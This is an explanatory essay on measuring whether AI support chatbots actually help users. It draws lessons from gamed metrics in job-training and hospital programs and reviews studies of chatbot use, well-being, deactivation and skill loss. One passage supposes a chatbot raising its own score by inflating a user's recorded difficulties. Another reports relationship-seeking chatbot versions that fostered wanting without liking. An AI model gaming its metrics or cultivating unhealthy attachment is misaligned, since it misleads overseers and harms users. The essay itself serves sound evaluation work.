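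Two years makes sense for housing, because a tenancy can last through its first lease and then fail when a temporary rent subsidy runs out. The six-month check catches placements that were unsuitable from the start earlier.

Bitfocus' *Overview of Measure 2* explains that a new stay in transitional or permanent housing counts as a return to homelessness only if it starts more than 14 days after the exit, so that a transfer between projects isn't counted as one. The definition of a good destination also depends on the service. For a street outreach team, moving someone into an emergency shelter is a success, according to the Institute for Community Alliances' *HUD System Performance Measures*. A shelter can't count a move to another shelter in the same way. The rules for successful placement exclude people who have died, so they count as neither successes nor failures.

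The measure of returns misses two groups. It relies on records from outreach teams, shelters and housing projects, so it leaves out someone who loses an apartment and sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa. It also covers only people who left for permanent housing, which excludes anyone who walks out of a shelter without saying where they are going.

The return rate is risky to use alone. The California Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency's *Performance Measure Guide* warns that placing more people in permanent housing may increase later returns if they don't get enough support. Suppose a city houses 100 people one year and ten of them become homeless again. The next year it houses 200, including many with more serious problems, and 30 become homeless again. The return rate has risen from 10% to 15%, but 170 people have kept their homes instead of 90. The city could lower the rate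 by going back to housing only the 100 easiest cases.

### Job training

Federal job-training programs have to report how many participants are employed in the second and fourth quarters after they exit. For someone who exits in February, those quarters are July to September and January to March of the following year. Employers report wages to state unemployment insurance systems every quarter, so officials can usually check employment without having to find the person. The first check allows time to get a job, and the second gives some idea of whether the work has lasted. Neither check catches all self-employment or cash work, and a person with only a few weeks of wages in that quarter counts as employed.

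A fixed rule sets the exit date as the date of the last service, once 90 days have passed without another. Under the earlier Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, agencies had more say over the date, and one of the main measures was whether a trainee had a job on the day the agency recorded the exit.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied how the agencies used that freedom. An agency could keep a trainee enrolled for up to 90 days after the training ended. Agencies tended to record an exit immediately if the trainee had a job and to wait if not, in case the trainee found one. An agency that had already secured its bonus for the year, or had no chance of it, could use the last month to record the exits of its unemployed trainees, who would otherwise have hurt the next year's score. Courty and Marschke found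 that this manipulation of exit dates made the training less effective.

The evidence on whether programs choose easier clients is mixed. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), Heckman, Smith and Taber found that caseworkers at a Texas training center favored the most disadvantaged applicants, even though this probably hurt the center's results. In Maine, however, Shen's *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System* (2003) found that addiction services treated fewer of the most severe cases among clients covered by the contracts after the state began rewarding results. How staff respond to the incentive to select clients seems to depend on their values and on how much money is at stake.

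A more basic problem is that an employed trainee might have found work without the training. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared the program's short-term measures with estimates of its effects from a randomized experiment. The measures were only weakly related to the training's long-term benefit, and sometimes negatively related to it.

### Hospital readmission penalties

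The largest test of a paired measure comes from American hospitals. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients come back too often. The program first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It compares the number of unplanned readmissions to any hospital within 30 days of discharge with the number expected given the patients' ages and illnesses. Thirty days is short enough for the quality of the original hospital's care to affect readmissions. The maximum penalty was 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments in the first year and is now 3%.

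Readmissions fell, which could mean that patients were better prepared to go home or that hospitals had become slower to readmit them. Patients don't count as readmitted if the hospital treats them in the emergency room or keeps them under observation without formally admitting them, or if they die at home.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA*, examined about eight million Medicare hospital stays. After the readmission penalties began, the rate of death within 30 days of discharge rose faster than its earlier trend, by 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Cardiology*, followed 115,245 heart failure patients. After the penalties began, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

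Khera and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *JAMA Network Open*, finding that deaths after discharge had already been rising for heart failure and pneumonia before Congress passed the law, and that the trend didn't change when the program was announced or when the penalties started. Hospitals were also admitting fewer mild cases in these years, so the patients they admitted were sicker on average and more likely to die whatever the hospital did.

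Part of the dispute is about when to start counting deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase for any of the three conditions when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge. A count that starts at admission isn't affected by whether a patient dies in the hospital or shortly after leaving it. This finding weakens the case that the penalties killed people, although it doesn't rule out harm to some patients. For heart attacks, even the count from discharge showed no increase.

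Some of the apparent success also came from a change in billing. Around the time the program began, Medicare started to accept more diagnoses on each hospital bill, which made patients look sicker on paper and raised the number of expected readmissions. Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Health Affairs*, calculated that this change accounted for about half of the fall in adjusted readmission rates for the targeted conditions.

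### Four rules for counting exits

A program that counts exits also needs to define which destinations count as success. TANF rewards states for any family that leaves, while HUD asks whether the person has moved into permanent housing. Counting the people who stopped using a support chatbot is like counting the families who left TANF, because it leaves out where they ended up. To count Ruth as a success, the company would need to have recorded her own goals at the start.

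An exit count needs a later follow-up that covers the person's condition as well as whether they came back. The wait can be as short as Medicare's 30 days or as long as HUD's two years. A company that checked only for a second login would repeat the weakness of the drug-treatment measure, because a user who has come to serious harm may be the least likely to return.

A company should fix the denominator of its success rate when users enter. If it labels 100 of its 1,000 January users as graduates and 90 of them stay away, it can report a success rate of 90% of graduates or 9% of all January users. Only the 9% figure falls if the company becomes more selective about whom it labels. The date of exit should also follow a fixed rule, as it now does in job training, because a team that can choose the date can choose one that makes its results look better.

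Measures of success should adjust for how difficult the cases are. Otherwise, a chatbot that attracts people with a week of poor sleep will score better than one that attracts people with years of it. Public Health England recommended reporting results separately for new and long-term opiate users, and since late 2018 Medicare has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of poor patients. The information used for the adjustment should be collected before the product has had any effect, preferably by someone with no stake in the score. If a chatbot could add to a user's list of difficulties later, it could improve its score, as hospitals' scores improved when their bills listed more diagnoses.

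## Whether heavier chatbot use goes with better or worse outcomes

If people who used a chatbot a certain amount reliably did better, a company could check whether people reached that amount instead of sending them follow-up questionnaires. Four recent studies compared how much people used a chatbot with how they were doing afterward, and their results conflict.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Character.AI users surveyed twice, about a year apart. The other two studies are of the mental health chatbot Ash. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* covers new users' first four weeks, and *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental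 Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows a smaller group for up to a year.

| Product | People | Design | Measure of use | What went with heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 981 adults | Four-week experiment in which people chose how long to chat | Minutes per day | More loneliness (+0.03), dependence (+0.10) and problematic use (+0.04), less socializing (−0.05) |
| Character.AI | 1,182 adults, of whom 439 answered again | Two surveys about 12 months apart | Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure | Lower well-being, partly through less time with other people (−0.02) |
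| Ash | 1,284 new users | Two surveys four weeks apart, no comparison group | Active days, sessions, minutes and messages | Slightly better functioning, except for messages (about 1% of the variation) |
| Ash (pilot) | 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms | Surveys over up to 12 months, no comparison group | Combined score for days, minutes and words | Worse symptom change in one group, better in another |

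The studies use different scales, so the sizes of these effects aren't comparable from row to row.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomized

Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They did not randomly assign how long people used it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

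People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. That adjustment can't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint statement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes the link between extended use and worse outcomes as a correlation that does not establish a cause.

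Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But voice also led people to chat for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal times therefore partly undoes the randomization, because a six-minute day was ordinary for expressive-voice users but long for text users.

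On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. It also had few heavy users, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI's companion study, an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group. Changes in that group's outcomes could easily be too small to notice in an average over all users.

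### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues tested whether time with an AI companion displaces time with people. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through lost contact, which is statistically significant but very small.

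After accounting for in-person time, the remaining direct link with well-being was −0.06 for intensity and −0.05 for both companionship and self-disclosure. None of these estimates was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the association between use and well-being. Their estimates don't support "mainly", because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no direct link. Taken at face value, the link through reduced contact makes up less than a third of the total association.

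The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, in-person time and well-being at the same time, and the first didn't measure in-person time. A person who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to Character.AI, which would produce the same pattern. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

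Unusually, the study includes people who left. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. This puts people like Ruth and people like Owen in the same group, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded the 108. A larger number never answered again, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them. The most intensive users and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences as far as statistical methods allow.

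### Regular users of Ash

In the larger Ash study, people rated their sleep, their relationships and their lives as a whole, and counted the days they had left home in the past week. All four measures improved over four weeks. Sleep quality, for example, rose from 4.4 to 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then asked how much of the variation in people's week-four scores each usage measure could explain, once they had accounted for scores at the start:

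| | Life satisfaction | Relationships | Sleep quality | Days out of the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.11% | 0.64% |
| Sessions | 0.97% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 0.76% |
| Minutes | 0.86% | 0.92% | 0.71% | 0.58% |
| Messages (not significant) | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.22% |

Ten more active days were associated with sleep that was 0.28 points better. An association that explains 1% of the variation has a correlation of 0.1. At that correlation, if use and outcome both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average use has about a 53% chance of an above-average outcome, only slightly above the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

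Minutes are also a doubtful measure of conversation. The median user logged 2,341 minutes over the four weeks, or more than 80 a day, but the median number of messages was only 510. That is more than four minutes per message, so the total probably includes a lot of time when the app was open but nobody was talking to it. The researchers capped each session at two hours to limit this problem.

A more serious problem is who answered. The questionnaires appeared inside the app, and the study included only people who completed the one at week four. Anyone who had felt better and left by then was missing. Here is how that could distort the result, with 1,000 invented users:

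| Group | People | Active days | Improvement in sleep | Answered at week four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quickly and left | 200 | 5 | 3 points | No |
| Got no benefit and left | 300 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Stayed, used it now and then | 200 | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| Stayed, used it most days | 300 | 22 | 1 point | Yes |

Among the 500 people who answered, heavier users improved more. Among all 1,000, the lightest users improved by an average of 1.2 points, more than the heaviest did. A researcher with only the week-four answers would conclude that regular use was better and could not discover the error.

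The researchers suggest that people may drop out because they are doing especially badly or because they feel well and no longer need support. Participants used Ash on a median of 19 days, compared with 11 in a random sample of other users. Even that sample included only people who had opened the app in their fourth week, so it left out people who stopped using the app early.

The paper still proposes that encouraging users to return consistently may support their functioning better than encouraging longer conversations. That goes beyond the evidence, because people who were getting better for other reasons may have found it easier to keep up a routine. The advice would also suit the company, Slingshot AI. Two of the paper's four authors work there, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from it. Because the paper clearly reports how weak the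 associations are, these ties don't justify dismissing its figures, but they are a reason for someone else to test the recommendation.

### Opposite results within one product

Hull and colleagues' pilot of Ash shows how an average can combine opposite patterns. They sorted the 299 participants by how their symptoms and social support changed over time. They also combined each person's active days, minutes and words into one engagement score, and compared it with the change in symptoms over the same two weeks. The table gives the change that went with one standard deviation more engagement. Negative numbers are better, because they mean that symptoms fell more:

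| Group | People | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not responding | 171 (57.2%) | +0.82 | +0.75 |
| Improving | 111 (37.1%) | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| Improving rapidly | 17 (5.7%) | −2.02 | −2.34 |

Among people who didn't respond, heavier use went with worse changes in symptoms. Among the rapid improvers, a very small group, it went with better ones. In the improving group, which falls between these two, engagement had almost no association with changes in anxiety. Hull and colleagues report a significant coefficient of −0.78 for this group, but that is the difference from the non-responders' coefficient of +0.75, and the two add up to −0.03.

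A company couldn't use these groups to interpret its logs, because it would need the symptom scores to know which group someone belonged to. With those scores, it could already see who was improving without the logs.

The pilot also followed people after their use had fallen. The median participant sent 51 messages a week during the first six weeks, 1.5 a week from then until six months, and none in the second half of the year. Yet the average depression score, which had dropped from 15.5 to 10.8 by week six, was 9.4 at 12 months. In the second half of the year, 106 people used Ash. The 12-month questionnaire had 185 respondents, so at least 79 of them had not used Ash during that half-year.

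This fits the idea from psychotherapy research that people stop when they have improved enough. But the 12-month average mixes people who had left with people who were still using Ash, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have recovered anyway. Here too the company was closely involved. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, another holds advisor shares, and the fifth has received a research grant from the company.

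### How all of these results can hold

People in greater need may use a chatbot more. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health made up 5.7% of conversations among people with more depressive symptoms and 3.1% among others. People with more symptoms also used ChatGPT more late at night and returned to mental health topics in more months.

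A helpful product can look harmful if people in more distress use it more. Suppose each hour with a chatbot lowers anyone's distress score by one point. A person who starts at 4 uses it for one hour and ends at 3. A person who starts at 12 uses it for four hours and ends at 8. The heavier user improved more but is still more distressed than the lighter user. Adjusting for starting scores would fix this example, but not one where the need arises later, such as when a user loses a job in the second week.

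Improvement can also change how much people use a chatbot, in either direction, and so can getting worse.

The products and their users also differ. Slingshot trained Ash on therapy transcripts and designed it to encourage activity outside the app, while Character.AI offers romantic partners and fictional characters. Discussing an assigned topic with ChatGPT for five minutes is a different kind of use from spending an evening with a companion chatbot. Because of these differences, one study could find benefit and another harm, and both could be right.

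Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning how much people use a chatbot. In the closest existing experiments, researchers ask some people to temporarily stop using AI.

### Why people use it

A company might do better to ask what people use a chatbot for. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 114 adults a year after they took part in an experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: getting things done or learning, entertainment, companionship, and escape from stress or problems. In the follow-up, they answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with the rest of their lives.

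All four motives predicted more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for much more of this link than how often people used it, even among people who had turned to AI for practical reasons. Neither loneliness nor how much people had used AI before the experiment was reliably associated with later problems.

The finding has limits besides the small sample. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they can't show that it had grown. They measured emotional use in the same survey, and the problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI for emotional support will score higher partly by definition. On a support chatbot, where almost all use is emotional, a rule based on this finding would flag Ruth along with everyone else.

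### Wanting a chatbot without liking it

Retention would be a better sign of benefit if people came back only to chatbots they liked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship, and assigned the versions at random.

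In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues took this sadness as a sign of wanting the chatbot, and ratings of how likeable and engaging it was as a sign of liking it:

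| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it more** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Did not want it more** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less might well have kept returning, and would then have looked like satisfied users on a retention chart. The chatbot's manner doesn't explain every case, since some people showed the same pattern with the colder versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the relationship-seeking versions caused one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. The estimate rises to one for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version are compared with people who discussed politics with a colder one.

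The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood during conversations but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Discussing emotional topics every day left people in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than discussing politics. These are average effects on the general public, so they don't rule out larger benefits or harms for some people.

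Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of how much people want a chatbot. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. But people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. Both measures suggest that people can become more attached to a chatbot that isn't doing them any good.

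### Following advice without benefiting

Another tempting proxy is whether people act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies instead.

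Two to three weeks after their conversations, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations also contained some suggestions. Getting personal advice briefly lowered people's well-being, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ.

A single conversation can't show what heavy use does, and some advice, such as a plan to change careers, takes more than three weeks to help. The study compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another, so both kinds might have helped, or neither. Still, a company that measured success by whether people followed advice would have scored the advice conversations highly, even though they helped people no more than conversations about hobbies did.

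The trial also shows that people will report back when a study is set up to follow up with them. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, though they had signed up through a paid research panel, unlike the users of a commercial app.

### Usage as a reason to ask

The evidence doesn't justify assuming that someone is doing well because their use is above or below a certain level. But usage can help a company decide whom to survey. If the developers of Ruth and Owen's chatbot could send only 100 questionnaires a week, they might send some to people whose use had changed sharply, such as someone who had started using it at 3 a.m. every day or someone who had stopped after talking to it every night.

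A team that contacts its lightest users to find people in trouble will probably miss most of them. If it had 1,000 users, and use was as weakly related to outcomes as in the larger Ash study, contacting the 100 lightest users would reach only about 13 of the 100 who were doing worst, compared with ten if it picked names at random. Sudden changes in a person's own use may be more informative than totals, but these studies didn't test that.

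Some of the questionnaires should therefore go to users chosen at random, including those who have left. Otherwise, the developers would learn only about people with unusual patterns and couldn't tell how many others they had missed. They also shouldn't treat a fall in unusual patterns as progress. Closing the app overnight would stop people from chatting at three in the morning without helping Owen sleep.

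## What happens when the product is taken away

A deactivation experiment can separate a product's effects from people's reasons for using it. Researchers recruit people who already use a product, choose some at random to give it up for a time, and compare how the two groups are doing at the end. Because the choice is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If the group that gave up the product ends up less lonely, continued use was leaving people lonelier than they would have been without it.

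### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The method of taking a product away from its users became prominent through an argument about social media. In the mid-2010s Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, campaigned under the slogan "time well spent" against apps built to hold people's attention. Mark Zuckerberg borrowed the phrase for Facebook in January 2018, saying he expected changes to its feed to reduce the time people spent there. Researchers took the app away from users to find out whether their time on it was well spent.

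In the best-known early experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people give up Facebook for four weeks. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that this improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that gain would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54% of it.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 US election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in partnership with Meta, which owns both products. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week.

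The researchers had the control group quit too, so that everyone would go through the same process and think of themselves as taking part in a study about quitting. Otherwise, the people who had quit might have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it, and the control group might have dropped out at a different rate. The drawback is that this design measures only the effect of the extra five weeks.

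People who left Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who left Instagram improved by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The researchers cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions, more than four times the gain from leaving Facebook.

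Data from participants' phones showed that they spent most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of replacing it with time outdoors. A chatbot experiment has the same problem if people who give up one chatbot switch to another.

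Allcott and colleagues also analyzed their data the usual way, by correlating use with emotional state. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a good reason to distrust correlations between chatbot use and well-being, because the error could make chatbots look either better or worse than they are.

### Habit and self-control

Paying people to leave a product altogether doesn't show how much they would choose to use it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) summarizes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then tried two things.

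Researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is evidence of habit, in the economists' sense that using something today increases how much a person uses it later.

The researchers also let some participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. 89% set limits without being paid to, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without it.

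The researchers used these results and a model of how people choose to estimate that 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems that habit made worse. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these minutes come from the impulsive self.

Cutting back improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations among the people who received payments, mostly because they concentrated better and felt less distracted. The limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04. Neither the payments nor the limits significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. So people can use a product more than they want to without being much worse off for it.

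The limits record a preference that a usage log doesn't contain. Two people who each chat for an hour a night look identical in the log, even if one of them has set a limit of 20 minutes. The researchers helped participants choose limits that matched their stated ideals, and they think the feature would have had a smaller effect without that help.

### What people charge to quit

Economists often value a free product by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, put that question to more than 1,000 American college students. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose earlier answers suggested they would accept it. So a student who exaggerated might miss a payment they would have accepted.

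They then changed the question, asking what it would be worth for everyone taking part at the student's university to quit together. Here are the averages for people who already used each platform:

| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the researchers are asking the others to quit too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
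| The student and all the others | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would have to be paid $55 to quit TikTok for four weeks, which is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users. But the average user would also pay $24 to have it gone from campus. Suppose a student's social life is worth 10 points if TikTok doesn't exist, 7 if everyone including her uses it, and 4 if everyone uses it except her. She loses three points by quitting alone, so she asks for money to quit, and the amount reflects how bad it is to be the only person left out. She would gain three points if TikTok disappeared, so she would also pay to get rid of it.

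How many users feel this way depends on the question. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform around. When the researchers asked with no money involved, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. Only 5% of respondents said that about a maps app, a product people use for reasons other than fear of missing out.

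A support chatbot probably has less of this problem, since Ruth loses nothing if her colleagues use one and she doesn't. It could arise in a class or an office where everybody else hands in work that AI has improved. People there would also want to be paid for falling behind if they quit. Habit might raise the amount further, because a person who finds it hard to stop may want to be paid for that discomfort as well as for losing what the product does for them. If a company advertised how much its users would demand to give up its chatbot, the figure would combine all of these.

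### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The closest equivalent experiment for chatbots took place between May and July 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants, which made it harder to switch to a rival, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

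These people were not using ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Even so, two weeks without AI changed their social lives. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations:

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterward |
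|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not reported |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Not reported |
| Mood | Not significant | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Broader well-being | Not significant | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Feeling competent | Not significant | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | Not significant | +0.18 |

In short daily surveys, people without AI also reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over time. The paper's summary says they also spent more time socializing, which slightly overstates the result. The average difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), although the gap grew significantly over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change.

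Zhao and colleagues favor the explanation that ChatGPT replaces small requests people would otherwise make of each other. In their written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives, so this can't be everyone's experience. But where it does happen, no measure of a single conversation could detect the loss. A conversation in which someone gets a good recipe from ChatGPT would count as a success, even if they would otherwise have phoned their mother for it.

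The experiment was small for measuring an effect as small as the one it found on loneliness. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Measuring each person several times gives them more precision than that target suggests, but an estimate that only just reaches significance is often too large. Because the experiment was small, the lack of a significant effect on mood isn't evidence that there was none. For comparison, it took nearly 20,000 people to establish that leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations.

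More people also dropped out of the control group. By the end of the intervention, 85.9% of those assigned to two weeks were still answering, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to one day, who had much less money at stake. This could have produced the result if the extra dropouts had become less lonely. To explain the whole effect, they would need to have improved by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than the control participants who stayed, which seems unlikely. A smaller difference could explain part of it. The researchers' own adjustment for dropouts gave results similar to the main analysis.

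Some participants cheated, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction by making the effect look smaller. Of the people who finished the two weeks, 81% had fully complied. If the rest got no benefit, an average effect of 0.10 would mean an effect of about 0.12 for those who fully complied.

When people gave up ChatGPT, those who had used it for longer became less lonely than newer users did. How many minutes a day they had spent on it made no difference. This fits other evidence that total usage is a poor guide to how people are doing. However, the length of time people had had their accounts was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

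### What people said and what the logs recorded

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had gone without AI for two weeks said they now spent 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group. Alone, this result would suggest that a forced break taught people to need the product less.

ChatGPT's own records, which 326 participants agreed to share, don't confirm it. People who had gone without ChatGPT for two weeks did spend about 68 fewer minutes on it over the fortnight than they had before the study, or roughly five fewer minutes a day. But the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes.

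The records may have missed a real difference, because fewer people shared them and they leave out other AI assistants. People who had just earned $80 for abstaining may also have liked to think of themselves as having cut down. That could have affected their answers about loneliness too, which the researchers also measured only by asking. Making the control group quit for a day reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people who quit for only a day have less reason to see themselves that way.

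A company that surveys its users should still keep its logs, because people don't reliably report how much they use their phones and chatbots. If a user says "I hardly need it now", the company should check that the log shows little use.

### Testing what people can do alone

Someone may want a chatbot to leave them more capable as well as happier. An unassisted test measures whether they have become more capable by taking the chatbot away and seeing how well they do.

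Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets out the quantities involved. Let *Y* be the quality of the work someone produces with the AI. Let *K*₀ be what they could do alone at the start, and *K*₁ what they can do alone after a period of use. What they have learned is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

An AI company can partly observe *Y* in its logs, but it can't observe Δ*K*, and *Y* can be high even when Δ*K* is zero or negative. People also improve through practice alone, so researchers have to compare users' Δ*K* with that of similar people who practiced without AI. If the chatbot had written Ruth a script for the talk with her manager, the script might have worked well, but her next dispute would test what she could do without the chatbot.

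The best-known experiment of this kind, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), took place in a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes spent four 90-minute sessions on math topics. One group practiced with textbooks and notes as a control, a second used a GPT-4 program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a version of the same model instructed to give hints instead of solutions. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

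Fan reports that during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group. The exam showed that the chatbot had left students worse off and that the tutor had no detectable benefit over a textbook, although practice scores alone would have made both programs look like great successes.

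Adults who program for a living show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

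The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster either, though they all finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

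Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
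| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
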